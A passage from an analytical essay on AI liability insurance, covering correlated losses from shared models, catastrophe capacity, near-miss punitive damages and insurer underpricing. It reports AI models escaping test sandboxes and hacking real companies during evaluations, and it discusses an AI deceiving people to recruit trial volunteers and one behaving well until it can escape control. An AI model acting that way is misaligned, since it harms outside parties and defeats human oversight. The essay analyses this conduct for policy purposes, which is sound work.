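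Some AI losses could take years to surface. An AI coding tool might add a security flaw that nobody exploits for three years, and rejected job applicants might learn only through a lawsuit that a screening tool had treated them unfairly. *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that cyber claims shifted in 2025 towards complex cases brought by third parties, which take longer to develop. For such risks, an insurer needs to search for harm that nobody has reported yet, for example by having specialists recheck a sample of old scans or code.

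### Signs of a stale assessment

A regulator can test whether an assessment is current by checking the insurer's file for the date of the last test of the developer's system and the model tested. If the developer's agents ran for a million hours last month, and 800,000 of those hours used models released after that test, the insurer has not assessed 80 percent of the activity it covers. The regulator can calculate the same share for new tools and permissions, since an old model with access to a payment system can be more dangerous than a new one without it.

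The insurer should also be able to name the events that would make it reopen an assessment before renewal, and show when one last led it to do so. It is a bad sign if the insurer rewrote a definition after the Hugging Face intrusion but didn't ask any developer about its sandbox. It is also a bad sign if a developer regularly launches its riskiest products in the weeks after renewal, when it can run them for most of a year at the old premium.

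Prices that don't respond to new evidence are a weaker sign of an outdated assessment, because competition can keep them low even when underwriters know the risk has risen. Sellers (2026) found in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* that cyber insurance was still getting cheaper in October, despite warnings from the head of JPMorgan. An insurer that knows the risk has risen but keeps its price down should have evidence of this in its files, such as a recent test or a new condition of cover. If the files contain only last January's questionnaire, the insurer probably doesn't know that the risk has risen.

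## Sizing losses that hit many policyholders at once or exceed insurers' capital

An insurer could inspect every customer closely, retest each new model and still go bankrupt. Those checks help it estimate the chance that one customer will have a loss, but not how many customers would have a loss on the same day or whether it could pay them all.

Very large losses create three problems. The first is accumulation, the exposure of many policies to a single event, such as a fault in a model that thousands of companies use. An insurer can reduce accumulation by counting its exposures and spreading them out. The second is a loss bigger than the capital insurers have available to pay it, which can happen even with a single policy. An insurer facing such a loss can only sell less cover or find others to share the risk. The third is harm that no payment could repair, such as the deaths of a million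 people. Insurance is useful for such harm only if it helps to prevent it.

### One fault and a thousand claims

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to companies that use AI agents. Each policy has a $10 million limit and a 1 percent chance each year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. The insurer expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million.

If the agents fail independently of one another, the total stays fairly close to $100 million a year. In the worst year in 200, the benchmark in European capital rules, the insurer would pay 18 or 19 claims. If all 1,000 agents instead run on the same model, and the 1 percent is the chance that the model fails for everyone, the insurer still pays $100 million a year on average. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other one.

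| How the 1% chance arises | Expected yearly losses | Loss in a 1-in-200 year | Loss in a 1-in-1,000 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent fails separately | $100 million | $180–190 million | About $210 million |
| 0.9% separate failures, 0.1% shared fault | $100 million | About $180 million | $10 billion |
| One shared fault | $100 million | $10 billion | $10 billion |

The mixed case is the easiest to miss because the shared fault is expected less than once in 200 years. An insurer with enough capital for a 1-in-200 year would therefore look as safe as one with no exposure to a shared fault.

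Accumulation also raises the price an insurer should charge. Suppose investors want an extra 8 percent a year on the capital the insurer holds for a 1-in-200 year. Before expenses, each policy should cost about $107,000 if the agents fail separately. If they all fail together, the insurer needs more than $9 billion of capital instead of about $83 million, and each policy should cost about $833,000. Each company's chance of a loss is the same in both cases, so an insurer that assessed customers one at a time would charge about an eighth of what it should when the agents fail together.

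An insurer that did the calculation would have a strong reason to reward precautions against a shared fault. A company that can switch to another model, or has a person approve large payments, might avoid the loss when the model fails. A precaution that removed the exposure completely would be worth about $833,000 a year to this insurer, but only $107,000 to one that assumed separate failures.

The insurer can also spread its policies across suppliers. If 250 customers use each of four unrelated models, and each model has a 1 percent chance of failing, the 1-in-200-year loss drops from $10 billion to $2.5 billion. To do this, the insurer has to know which model each customer uses, and insurers generally don't.

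Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that "ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". One supplier's error also disrupted many unrelated companies in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, which CSIS cites as an example of the same pattern. CSIS therefore draws too sharp a contrast when it argues that this pattern makes AI different from cyber risk, where a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. The $10 billion case is also an extreme, because a defect in a shared model would hurt a hospital more than a shop with a chatbot, and some customers would catch it in time. Insurers have no record of such events to help them estimate what fraction of customers would claim.

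### Four AI developers and one testing firm

A shared supplier can also be a company that tests models. Irregular, a startup, tests how well AI models can hack computer systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes it as a firm that top AI labs trust to evaluate their most advanced systems.

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic said three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests with Irregular. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left a connection open. Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that a few days later OpenAI disclosed a similar case, in which its model attacked a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target.

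Meta followed with its own disclosure on August 5. It said a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that this test also had a fictional target with a real company's name, and that Google has since worked with Irregular to change the testing process. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July was separate, and the agents in that case found their own way out.

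Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the main fault in the breaches was one badly configured test environment, and that people had misread them as four labs losing control of four models. That is fair, but the models' abilities also mattered, because a weaker model with the same open connection might have done no damage.

An insurer that covered all four developers but assessed each one separately would have treated their risks as unrelated, even though one configuration error could have produced claims on all four policies. Google said its model's break-ins caused the companies no harm, so the episode shows how claims could arrive together but gives little evidence of how large they might be.

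It also complicates the advice that insurers should require outside specialists to attack a developer's systems. If every insurer accepts the same few testing firms, a fault at one firm could cause losses for many policyholders at once. An insurer should record who tests each developer and check how that firm isolates its tests from the internet. It should also require developers to report a supplier's fault quickly. Irregular told the developers about the problem in late July, but an insurer that relied on public announcements would not have learned that Google was affected until mid-September.

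### Terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, even after earlier attacks had caused hundreds of millions of dollars of damage. The 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of about $80 billion of total damage, making them the most expensive event in insurance history at the time. Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. Having lost so much capital, they also cut back cover unrelated to terrorism. Trout reports that the price Chicago's O'Hare airport paid for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

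Before 2001, insurance policies covered terrorism silently, without naming it or charging extra for it, and owners of likely targets got no discount for protecting them. Most AI risk is covered the same way in 2026. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew this free cover just when companies most wanted it.

Life insurers, which already modelled epidemics and must hold capital against them under European rules, coped fairly well with COVID-19. However, insurers that sold business-interruption cover, which replaces income a company loses when it has to close, took heavy losses. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

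Cyber insurers' low loss ratio in 2017 doesn't show that they had correctly priced NotPetya, an attack that spread to companies around the world. Trout cites the ratio as one reason to think cyber insurance has passed several large tests. American cyber insurers wrote just $1.9 billion of premiums that year, so their ratio of 32.4 percent means they paid roughly $600 million for all cyber claims. At least four fifths of NotPetya's $3 billion insured cost must have fallen on foreign insurers, other kinds of policy or other years. The drug maker Merck, for example, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance and settled only in 2024.

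The CrowdStrike outage is a closer match for a failure in a shared AI model. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed its customers' computers around the world. Estimates of insured losses ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports suggested that premiums had not risen much.

Insurers model disasters larger than either event. Coalition, a cyber insurer, estimated in 2023 that American insurers should expect a $30 billion cyber loss once in 250 years. That is ten times the loss from NotPetya and more than four times the $7.2 billion in premiums that American cyber insurers wrote in 2022. Trout acknowledges that people in the industry disagree about whether the worst has already happened.

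### Do insurers price the risks they recognise?

Trout uses these cases as evidence that insurers price uncertain risks competently only once they recognise them. He calls the recognised ones "known unknowns" and those insurers have never considered "unknown unknowns". Pandemics were a known unknown for life insurers but an unknown unknown for sellers of business-interruption cover. If Trout is right, a regulator could improve insurers' pricing simply by making them think about a disaster before it happens.

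The failures fit his account well, but the successes could have other explanations. One is luck, since a long run of good loss ratios is weak evidence that insurers have priced a rare disaster correctly. If insurers believe a disaster happens once in 200 years when it actually happens once in 50, they charge a quarter of what they should. They still have a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without a disaster and making a profit every year.

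Policy limits and exclusions explain even more. An insurer with a $10 million limit has to estimate how often losses will reach $10 million, but not whether they would stop at $11 million or $11 billion. Limits protect nuclear insurers as well as cyber insurers, and nuclear insurers' estimates have the best long-term record. The 2020 SolarWinds attack alarmed governments but cost insurers little because most of the damage was uninsured.

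Recognising a risk can also lead insurers to avoid it. In the 1990s the press widely covered the millennium bug, which people feared would make computers fail on January 1, 2000. Insurers took extensive steps to exclude it from their policies and pressed customers to fix their software. This pressure may well have reduced harm, but we can't infer from it whether insurers could have priced the risk.

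Known risks are also much easier to tell from unknown ones in hindsight. Insurers knew about terrorism in 2000 and about pandemics in 2019, but they had failed to imagine an attack on the scale of September 11 or governments closing businesses for months. Similarly, reading about rogue AI agents is not enough for an insurer to recognise the risk. It also has to work out which of its policies would pay, and how many at once.

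So the evidence supports a weaker conclusion than Trout's, which is that insurers that recognise a risk usually survive it, largely by refusing to cover the worst part. Their results can't show how well they would price that part, because they didn't sell cover for it. Trout fairly notes in their defence that governments and financial markets also failed to foresee September 11 and the lockdowns.

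### How much catastrophic cover might be for sale

Trout asked people in the industry what catastrophic cover for a leading AI developer would cost. He reports that a few large specialist insurers might sell a policy of up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy's limit. A $500 million policy would therefore cost $30 million to $50 million a year. By comparison, cyber insurance typically costs 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit, and professional liability cover for technology companies 0.3 to 3 percent. Much beyond $500 million, Trout expects the market to fail for lack of sellers.

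These figures are little better than informed guesses. Trout doesn't name the insurers or say how many he spoke to, and they were discussing a hypothetical policy, so they lost nothing by quoting a high price. Trout also works for a company that arranges AI insurance. His ceiling is at least consistent with the $300 million of cover that OpenAI reportedly bought, and with Kalinich's statement that the industry does not yet have enough capacity for model developers. But Aon, where Kalinich works, arranged OpenAI's policy, so those two pieces of evidence are not fully independent.

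The estimates are even less informative about how dangerous insurers think AI is, because the price of a policy also covers the cost of capital. In the shared-model example, policies cost about 8 percent of the limit, although the chance of a loss was only 1 percent a year. A regulator who assumed that every loss used up the whole limit might take a price of 6 to 10 percent to mean that insurers expect a loss every 10 to 17 years, which could overstate the odds several times over. Insurers also tend to charge more at first for a new risk because they are unsure of it.

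### Where the insurer's incentive stops

An insurer has no financial reason to prevent damage above its policy limit. Its own bankruptcy can set a lower ceiling still.

Suppose the insurer with 1,000 policies has $3 billion of capital and charges $107,000 for each policy. If the shared model fails, the insurer owes $10 billion but can pay only about $3.1 billion. Policyholders and victims bear the other $6.9 billion, unless a guarantee fund covers some of it. The insurer's owners therefore face an expected loss of $31 million a year, although expected claims are $100 million. A safeguard that halved the chance of the shared fault would reduce expected claims by $50 million a year, but the owners would gain less than $16 million of that.

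The insurer has itself become judgment-proof. It could charge $40,000 for a policy with expected claims of $100,000, and its owners would still expect a profit. A better-capitalised insurer couldn't match that price.

Trout argues, however, that an insurer whose managers want it to survive will take more care over a loss that could destroy it, and that regulators reinforce this by intervening as its capital runs down. Industry insiders also told him that insurers pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. Some evidence from environmental insurance fits this pattern. In studies Trout cites, cover for small, frequent pollution made companies less careful or had at best a weak benefit, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce harm.

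Those disasters were large for the polluter but small enough for insurers to pay. The incentive is probably strongest when a loss would badly hurt the insurer without bankrupting it, and damage beyond the point of bankruptcy adds no further incentive. Insurers normally take on a new risk with small coverage limits, then adjust as claims come in, but an insurer that waits for data on catastrophes may not survive the first claim. Trout finds that insurers usually leave such markets unless the government intervenes.

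Some harms are hard to insure even when each victim's loss is modest. Tran (2026) observes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that slow, widespread damage such as climate change already exceeds what insurance and reinsurance markets can absorb. AI harms that cross borders also raise disputes about which country's courts and rules apply, so victims may struggle to claim on a policy that would otherwise have paid.

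### Punitive damages for near misses

The developer's incentive to prevent harm is also limited. If an AI system killed a million people, the damages would bankrupt its developer and exceed any plausible insurance payout, so the developer would lose no more if the system killed two million. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil proposes charging developers for this kind of risk before a catastrophe happens. Weil also co-wrote the 2024 paper recommending strict liability for some AI harms.

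Weil would use punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Compensation would cover their injuries, and Weil would add punitive damages because the developer released a system that deceives people to reach its goals and might have done something far worse.

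In an invented example, a developer's systems have a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. If 1,000 near misses happen for every catastrophe, the developer will have a near miss about every ten years. Punitive damages of $1 billion for each near miss would cost it an average of $100 million a year, equal to the expected harm, and a large developer could pay them. Charging damages for near misses also makes the risk easier to insure, because insurers can learn more from a $1 billion claim once a decade than from a $1 trillion claim once in 10,000 years.

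But if only 10 near misses happen for every catastrophe, each award would have to be $100 billion, and bankruptcy would again limit what the developer pays. Weil accepts this, and says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as they do drugs. By his own reasoning, near misses could be rarest where the danger is greatest, since a system that understands its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control.

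Courts would also have to estimate the size of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and Weil says researchers still need to develop methods for doing this. The US Supreme Court's 2003 decision in State Farm v. Campbell is another obstacle. It held that punitive damages will rarely be constitutional if they exceed nine times the compensation, and Weil's awards might need to be hundreds of times the compensation. Some states, including New York and California, don't allow insurers to pay punitive damages. A developer there would have to pay them itself, so its insurer would have no reason to care about near misses.

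The proposal could also encourage secrecy. Google told reporters that it saw no need to disclose its model's break-ins publicly because they had caused no harm. If admitting a near miss could cost $1 billion, developers would have much more reason to stay quiet, so the proposal needs a duty to report incidents and protection for employees who reveal them. Even then, liability would not solve several problems that Weil lists. Companies would still underinvest in safety research that benefits everyone, and some might move to countries with weaker laws.

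### Making insurers imagine a disaster

Scenario exercises are meant to turn an unknown risk into a known one by having insurers estimate what a specific disaster would cost them. The US Treasury runs the best-developed example, under a programme that Congress created in 2002 to share terrorism losses between insurers and the government. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI.

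Each year Treasury officials send insurers a detailed account of a hypothetical attack, and insurers estimate their losses and how much they and the government would each have to pay. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes in central Atlanta. Officials specified the day and time, map coordinates, amount of explosive and wind direction, and asked for estimates of property damage, lost business and workers' medical costs. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion.

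All but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90 percent respond. Federal records suggest more than 700 companies took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a 2023 exercise by Lloyd's of London. The programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues argue that insurers are better at this work than the security experts who usually run war games, because insurers already employ statisticians to estimate losses and have money at stake in those estimates.

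An AI version would have trouble with scale, because an AI disaster could be global and trigger other disasters, whereas a terrorist attack happens in a particular place. Carpenter and colleagues reply that the consequences would often resemble events insurers already study, such as a cyberattack or a disease outbreak, whatever part AI played in causing them. They add that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in late 2001.

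A more practical difficulty is that insurers may not know which customers depend on the AI model that fails, whereas the Atlanta exercise works because they know where their customers' buildings are. The first AI exercise might mainly show that insurers lack this information, and that finding alone would justify running it. The terrorism exercise also estimates only the cost of a given attack, and an insurer needs the likelihood as well to set a price.

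*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for estimating catastrophic losses. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined. One team writes detailed scenarios, including what causes the disaster and what might stop it. A separate team of underwriters estimates the likelihood and cost of each scenario. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process starts again.

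The mathematics builds on a standard insurance model, in which the total loss over a period *t* is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that period, and each Z is the cost of one. Suppose an insurer's only AI claims so far are chatbot errors that cost $40 million a year. If it relies on experience alone, it estimates next year's losses at $40 million. A scenario team then describes a failure in a shared model, and the underwriters give it a 1 percent chance and a cost of $10 billion. The estimate rises by $100 million, to $140 million, but still includes nothing for disasters that nobody has imagined.

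Carpenter and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, repeating this process gives more complete estimates than relying on past events. They also expect it to calm exaggerated fears, because underwriters would give implausible stories a low probability. Their result comes from a model and doesn't show that real underwriters can tell a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent one. Confusing the two would change the estimate in the example by $90 million.

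Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is a sensible precaution, because vivid detail makes a story more convincing even though each added detail makes that exact story less likely. The underwriters should also make their estimates separately from one another. Moody's, a financial analysis company, is developing a commercial tool that assigns losses in the terrorism exercise. If most insurers use one tool, 700 matching answers could all contain the same mistake.

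### Checking whether the insurer could pay

A regulator can start by asking the insurer to list the models, cloud providers and testing firms its customers depend on most, and the combined limits of the policies exposed to each. If 400 policies with $10 million limits depend on one model, the insurer could owe $4 billion when that model fails. An insurer with $3 billion of capital needs to explain who would pay the other $1 billion. If it can't produce the list, it probably calculated its capital by assuming that customers' losses occur separately.

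If an insurer relies on reinsurance, the regulator should check how much the same reinsurer has promised other insurers for the same event. The insurer may also have capped what it pays for any one event across all its policies. If that cap is $1 billion and 1,000 customers each lose $10 million, each receives only $1 million. The cap protects the insurer's solvency, but it leaves each customer's victims with a tenth of the cover, even if the law required every company to carry the full $10 million.

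A low loss ratio is not evidence on any of these questions, because an insurer that has badly underpriced a catastrophe will report excellent results until the year it happens. The insurer's scenario files are better evidence. If every scenario resembles an event that has already happened, the insurer is still estimating future disasters from past ones. The files should also record a decision the insurer made because of the scenarios, such as capping policies that depend on one AI model or offering a discount to customers that can switch to another.

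## Spotting when competition lowers underwriting standards

Suppose the refund agent's insurer prices the risk accurately, charging $135,000 a year if a person checks every large refund and $270,000 if nobody does. Then a competitor offers the same cover for $120,000 and doesn't ask about the check. The company can save $15,000 on its premium and $60,000 by dropping the check, so it switches. Its expected loss doubles to $200,000, which is $80,000 more than its new insurer charges. The first insurer can either let the customer go or lower its price and stop asking about the check too.

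An insurer might make such an offer knowingly, to build up business in a new line. It might also have misjudged the risk, or be cutting prices because everyone else is. Even when nobody underprices, competition can discourage an insurer from making its customers safer, because a rival can take those customers at the next renewal.

### Paying for market share and claims data

Trout points out that insurers competing for a new market may charge too little for the risk, both to win customers and to collect claims data faster than their rivals.

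Without the refund check, expected claims and expenses come to $240,000 a policy. Suppose an insurer can sell 100 policies at the full price of $270,000, or 400 at $180,000. At the lower price it expects to lose $60,000 on each policy, or $24 million a year, but it also expects eight claims a year instead of two. When it expects two, a year's count tells it little, because zero or four would be unremarkable. When it expects eight, the count will fall between five and eleven in about four years out of five, so the insurer gets a usable estimate much sooner.

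Selling cheap cover is then a form of research spending, and it can pay off where the risk is stable. It is a worse investment for AI agents, because the claims record becomes less useful as the systems change, and insurers can learn little about a rare disaster from small claims. Meanwhile, 400 companies pay premiums that are too low for their risk, so they have less reason to reduce it.

Individual underwriters can have their own reasons to underprice. Trout cites a suggestion that where claims take years to arrive, underwriters may sell as many policies as they can now and leave the losses to their successors. He also thinks underpricing could get worse if governments required AI companies to buy insurance but accepted policies from financially weak insurers, because insurers could then keep undercutting each other. He doesn't expect a large effect, since weak insurers may avoid such a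 new market and uncertainty about AI pushes premiums up.

### The winner's curse

An insurer can also charge too little by mistake. Big I, an American association of insurance agents, quotes a 2009 working party that compared insurance to a reverse auction. The customer usually takes the lowest quote, so the most optimistic estimate sets the price. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Suppose an AI developer's true expected loss is $10 million a year and several insurers estimate it independently. Their estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true figure with a standard deviation of $3 million, so about two thirds fall between $7 million and $13 million. Each insurer adds the 35 percent loading from the refund example, and the lowest bid wins. The results are as follows.

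| Insurers bidding | Average of the lowest estimate | Premium with 35% loading | Expected claims as a share of that premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | $13.5 million | 74% |
| 2 | $8.3 million | $11.2 million | 89% |
| 5 | $6.5 million | $8.8 million | 114% |
| 10 | $5.4 million | $7.3 million | 138% |

With five bidders, the winner can expect to lose money even though it followed its usual method and its estimates are right on average. It wins mostly when its estimate is too optimistic.

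An experienced bidder corrects for this by assuming that if it wins, its estimate was probably the lowest. With five bidders, the lowest estimate is on average $3.5 million too low, so each insurer should add $3.5 million to its own estimate before it adds the loading. The correction is $1.7 million with two bidders and $4.6 million with ten. An insurer with more rivals should therefore bid further above its own estimate, but competitive pressure pushes it to bid lower.

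Harrington and Danzon (1994), in *Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets*, explain that the correction depends on knowing how rivals arrive at their bids and how widely the estimates vary. Established insurers have plausibly learned this, but a newcomer may not have. Suppose four insurers add the $3.5 million correction and one newcomer adds nothing. Ignoring the loading, the newcomer wins about 55 percent of the contracts instead of 20 percent, and charges an average of $8.2 million for a risk that costs $10 million. Its sales figures will look excellent, and the losses will appear only when the claims arrive.

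Better information reduces the problem by making insurers' estimates vary less. If the standard deviation were $1 million, the lowest of five estimates would average $8.8 million. Insurers of AI agents have few claims on which to base their estimates, so theirs probably vary a great deal.

The winner's curse can affect safety conditions as well as prices. Suppose a new monitoring tool reduces losses by 10 percent, and five insurers guess at its effect. The insurer with the highest guess, say 50 percent, will offer the largest discount for the tool and attract the companies that use it. That discount is far larger than the tool's effect justifies, so developers may buy the tool instead of something that works better.

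### Hard and soft markets

Prices for business insurance tend to rise and fall across the whole market, a pattern insurers call the underwriting cycle. In a soft market, insurers compete intensely, prices fall and conditions loosen. In a hard market, prices jump, insurers cut limits and some customers cannot find cover.

*Price, Financial Quality, and Capital Flows in Insurance Markets* (Cummins and Danzon, 1997) discusses one explanation for why insurance prices rise and fall. Insurers hold capital to pay unexpected claims, but holding it is expensive, partly because of taxes. Raising new money from investors costs more than keeping past profits, so insurers rebuild their capital slowly after a disaster. Suppose an insurer sells no more than $2 of premium for each $1 of capital. If it has $100 million of capital and loses $30 million, the most premium it can sell drops from $200 million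 to $140 million. When many insurers shrink at once, customers compete for the remaining coverage and prices rise. The higher profits then attract new capital, and competition pushes prices down again.

This explains hard markets better than soft ones. Harrington and Danzon note that earlier research found little evidence that changes in capital moved prices in soft markets. That leaves open whether competition can push prices below the expected cost of claims.

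Insurers can also cut prices without lowering their standards when interest rates are high, because they invest premiums until they have to pay claims. To pay a $1 million claim in five years, an insurer needs $784,000 today if it earns 5 percent a year, but only $567,000 if it earns 12 percent. American liability premiums fell in the early 1980s partly for this reason, so a regulator who treated every price cut as a lapse in standards would have misread part of that fall.

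The cycle affects safety by changing how much an insurer can demand. In a hard market, a company that objects to a test may not find another insurer, and Trout thinks insurers then have both the money and the leverage to insist on precautions. In a soft market, the company's broker can find an insurer that doesn't require the test. Brokers can also apply this pressure across many clients, as Marsh did in October when it warned insurers that it would send clients elsewhere if they imposed AI exclusions. Marsh was objecting to lost cover, but a broker could use the same threat against an unpopular safety condition.

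### When a rival takes the safer customer

Abraham and Schwarcz, law professors who doubt that insurers reduce risk below its uninsured level, identified a problem that arises even when every insurer prices correctly. After one insurer pays to make a customer safer, competitors that paid nothing can offer that customer a lower premium.

Suppose an insurer could pay specialists $100,000 to attack a company's AI agent and fix the weaknesses they find. The work would cut expected claims by $80,000 a year for three years, or $240,000 in total. The insurer would keep the first year's $80,000 because the premium is fixed until renewal. At renewal, a rival would offer to charge $80,000 less, and the first insurer would have to match the offer or lose the customer. Either way, it would recover only $80,000 of the $100,000, so it doesn't order the work.

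*Dynamic Prevention in Short Term Insurance Contracts* derives a similar result from a mathematical model. In the model, insurers are better than their customers at preventing disasters, and their preventive work has lasting benefits. But they delay investing in it when they foresee that customers may switch insurers or renegotiate once the work is done.

The spillover also discourages research, because an insurer that discovers how to stop agents from escaping a test network helps its competitors' customers too. Trout cites studies in which insurers without competitors invested more in reducing losses. *Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly* (Hofmann, 2007) presents a model in which a monopoly insurer can bring about the right amount of prevention. A company whose agent has become much safer might also stop buying insurance altogether, unless cover is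 compulsory.

The argument applies only to precautions that the insurer pays for. If the company in the example pays the $100,000 itself, it can save $160,000 on its premiums in the second and third years, whichever insurer it uses. Competition then helps, because it forces insurers to pass on the saving. So an insurer can still require and reward a precaution, as Ben-Shahar and Logue argue, even when it has little reason to buy it for the customer.

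The rival must also be able to tell that the customer has become safer. If only the first insurer has seen the test results, other insurers will still quote prices based on the old risk, and the first insurer can keep part of the saving. A public safety certificate removes that advantage, which helps customers benefit from their own precautions but makes it harder for an insurer to recover what it spends on them. A regime that relies on shared certificates should therefore fund research another way, such as through a levy on every insurer in the market.

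### American liability insurers in the early 1980s

Harrington and Danzon tested whether insurers underprice in soft markets. American general liability insurance became scarce and expensive in the mid-1980s, after several years of falling prices. Many people in the industry blamed insurers for cutting prices to keep market share. Alternatively, court cases may have cost insurers more than anyone could have predicted.

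The two economists considered which insurers would have cut prices too far. One possibility was an insurer with overly optimistic information, which would win business by underpricing it (the winner's curse). Another was an insurer with little to lose, whose owners could walk away if claims bankrupted it. Many of its customers would have little reason to avoid it, because guarantee funds would pay their claims. Stronger insurers may then cut their own prices for a while, because losing a customer also means losing the profit on future renewals.

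Harrington and Danzon could not observe prices for identical policies, so they looked for underpricing indirectly. At the end of each year, an insurer estimates what that year's accidents will eventually cost. An insurer that has charged too little can hide this by estimating too low, but it has to raise the estimate as claims come in. They compared each insurer's first estimate with its estimate five years later, for about 240 insurers a year from 1980 to 1982.

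| Change in the estimate after five years | 1980 accidents | 1981 accidents | 1982 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average insurer | +18.6% | +29.3% | +39.0% |
| Median insurer | +7.4% | +11.3% | +19.9% |
| The tenth of insurers with the largest increases | At least +74.2% | At least +110.6% | At least +119.6% |

A large increase could come from underpricing or from an unlucky choice of business. Underpricing should also attract customers, so the study looked for features of insurers that went with both larger increases and faster premium growth.

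Heavy use of reinsurance fitted that pattern. Regulators subtracted what reinsurers owed an insurer before judging its debts, so reinsurance could make rapid growth look safer than it was. An insurer whose reinsurers owed it an extra amount equal to 10% of its assets later raised its estimates by 6 to 27 percentage points more, depending on the year, and grew 6 to 10 points faster. Mutual insurers, owned by their policyholders, raised their estimates by 14 to 37 points less than insurers owned by shareholders, and grew more slowly. Only the smallest effects, the 6-point increase in estimates and the mutuals' slower growth in 1982, were clearly too weak to be reliable.

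Inexperience mattered less than the winner's curse would suggest. Newcomers grew faster in some years, but they did not later raise their estimates more than other insurers did. Harrington and Danzon concluded that some insurers had underpriced because they had weak incentives to stay solvent, and probably not out of ignorance. They also concluded that claims had risen unexpectedly across the industry, which hurt careful insurers too.

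The study is among the best evidence that competition can push prices below cost, but it covers only insurers that survived for five years, which leaves out some of the worst cases. The economists' further tests suggested that this made little difference. When they removed a few extreme insurers, however, the link between growth and rising estimates became less certain in two of the three years. Harrington, Danzon and Epstein (2008) report in *Crises in Medical Malpractice Insurance* that research on the soft market of the mid-to-late 1990s also found evidence that some firms cut prices excessively.

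The finding about inexperience may not apply to AI. The study had at most 25 newcomers a year, who collected between 2 and 4 percent of premiums in a market where other insurers had decades of claims. Nearly everyone who sells specialist AI cover is a newcomer, with no veterans whose prices they could copy. The finding about weak incentives is more likely to apply, because it depends on what an insurer's owners stand to lose rather than on the kind of risk.

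### Directors' liability, HIH and the bond insurers

Competition can loosen insurers' supervision without bankrupting anyone. In research first circulated in 2006, American law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for company directors' insurance. These policies pay when shareholders sue, so the insurers had a reason to watch how companies were run. Baker and Griffith found that insurers examined companies before quoting a price, but did not monitor them during the policy or control the companies' legal spending.

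Baker and Griffith attribute much of this to the managers who buy the policies. Managers benefit personally from the cover and don't want an insurer supervising them. Competition lets them avoid this, since an insurer that insisted on sitting in on board meetings would lose business to one that didn't. Interviews can't show how many shareholder lawsuits better monitoring would have prevented. But a frontier developer's managers would have the same reason to prefer an insurer that asks for a yearly meeting over one that asks for continuous access to the logs.

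The collapse of HIH, one of Australia's largest insurers, shows how long an insurer can keep underpricing. HIH failed in March 2001 with a shortfall that investigators put at between A$3.6 billion and A$5.3 billion. Two years later, a royal commission under the judge Neville Owen reported that HIH had not set aside enough money for claims. It had charged too little for past policies and was using current income to pay the claims on them. An insurer in that position has to keep selling, even at poor prices, because it needs new premiums to pay old claims.

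HIH also used reinsurance contracts that made its accounts look healthier without removing much risk, as Harrington and Danzon suspected some American insurers of doing. The commission mainly blamed bad management, so the case doesn't clearly show the effects of competition. Still, HIH's competitors had to compete with its prices for years. Liability premiums in Australia rose sharply after HIH failed, although the September 11 attacks pushed up insurance prices around the world in the same year.

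MBIA, Ambac and other American bond insurers started by guaranteeing municipal bonds, which cities and states very rarely fail to repay. In the years before 2008, they looked for growth by insuring securities backed by mortgages, a risk they understood less well. Some of these securities were assembled from pieces of other mortgage securities. The insurers charged little because they expected to pay almost nothing in claims. When American house prices fell, many of the securities failed together. MBIA and Ambac lost their top credit ratings in 2008, and Ambac's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2010.

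The bond insurers earned their excellent claims record on municipal bonds. An AI insurer could make the same mistake if it insured customer-service chatbots profitably for three years and then used that record to justify cheap cover for agents that control payments or power grids.

### Have cyber insurers' conditions survived falling prices?

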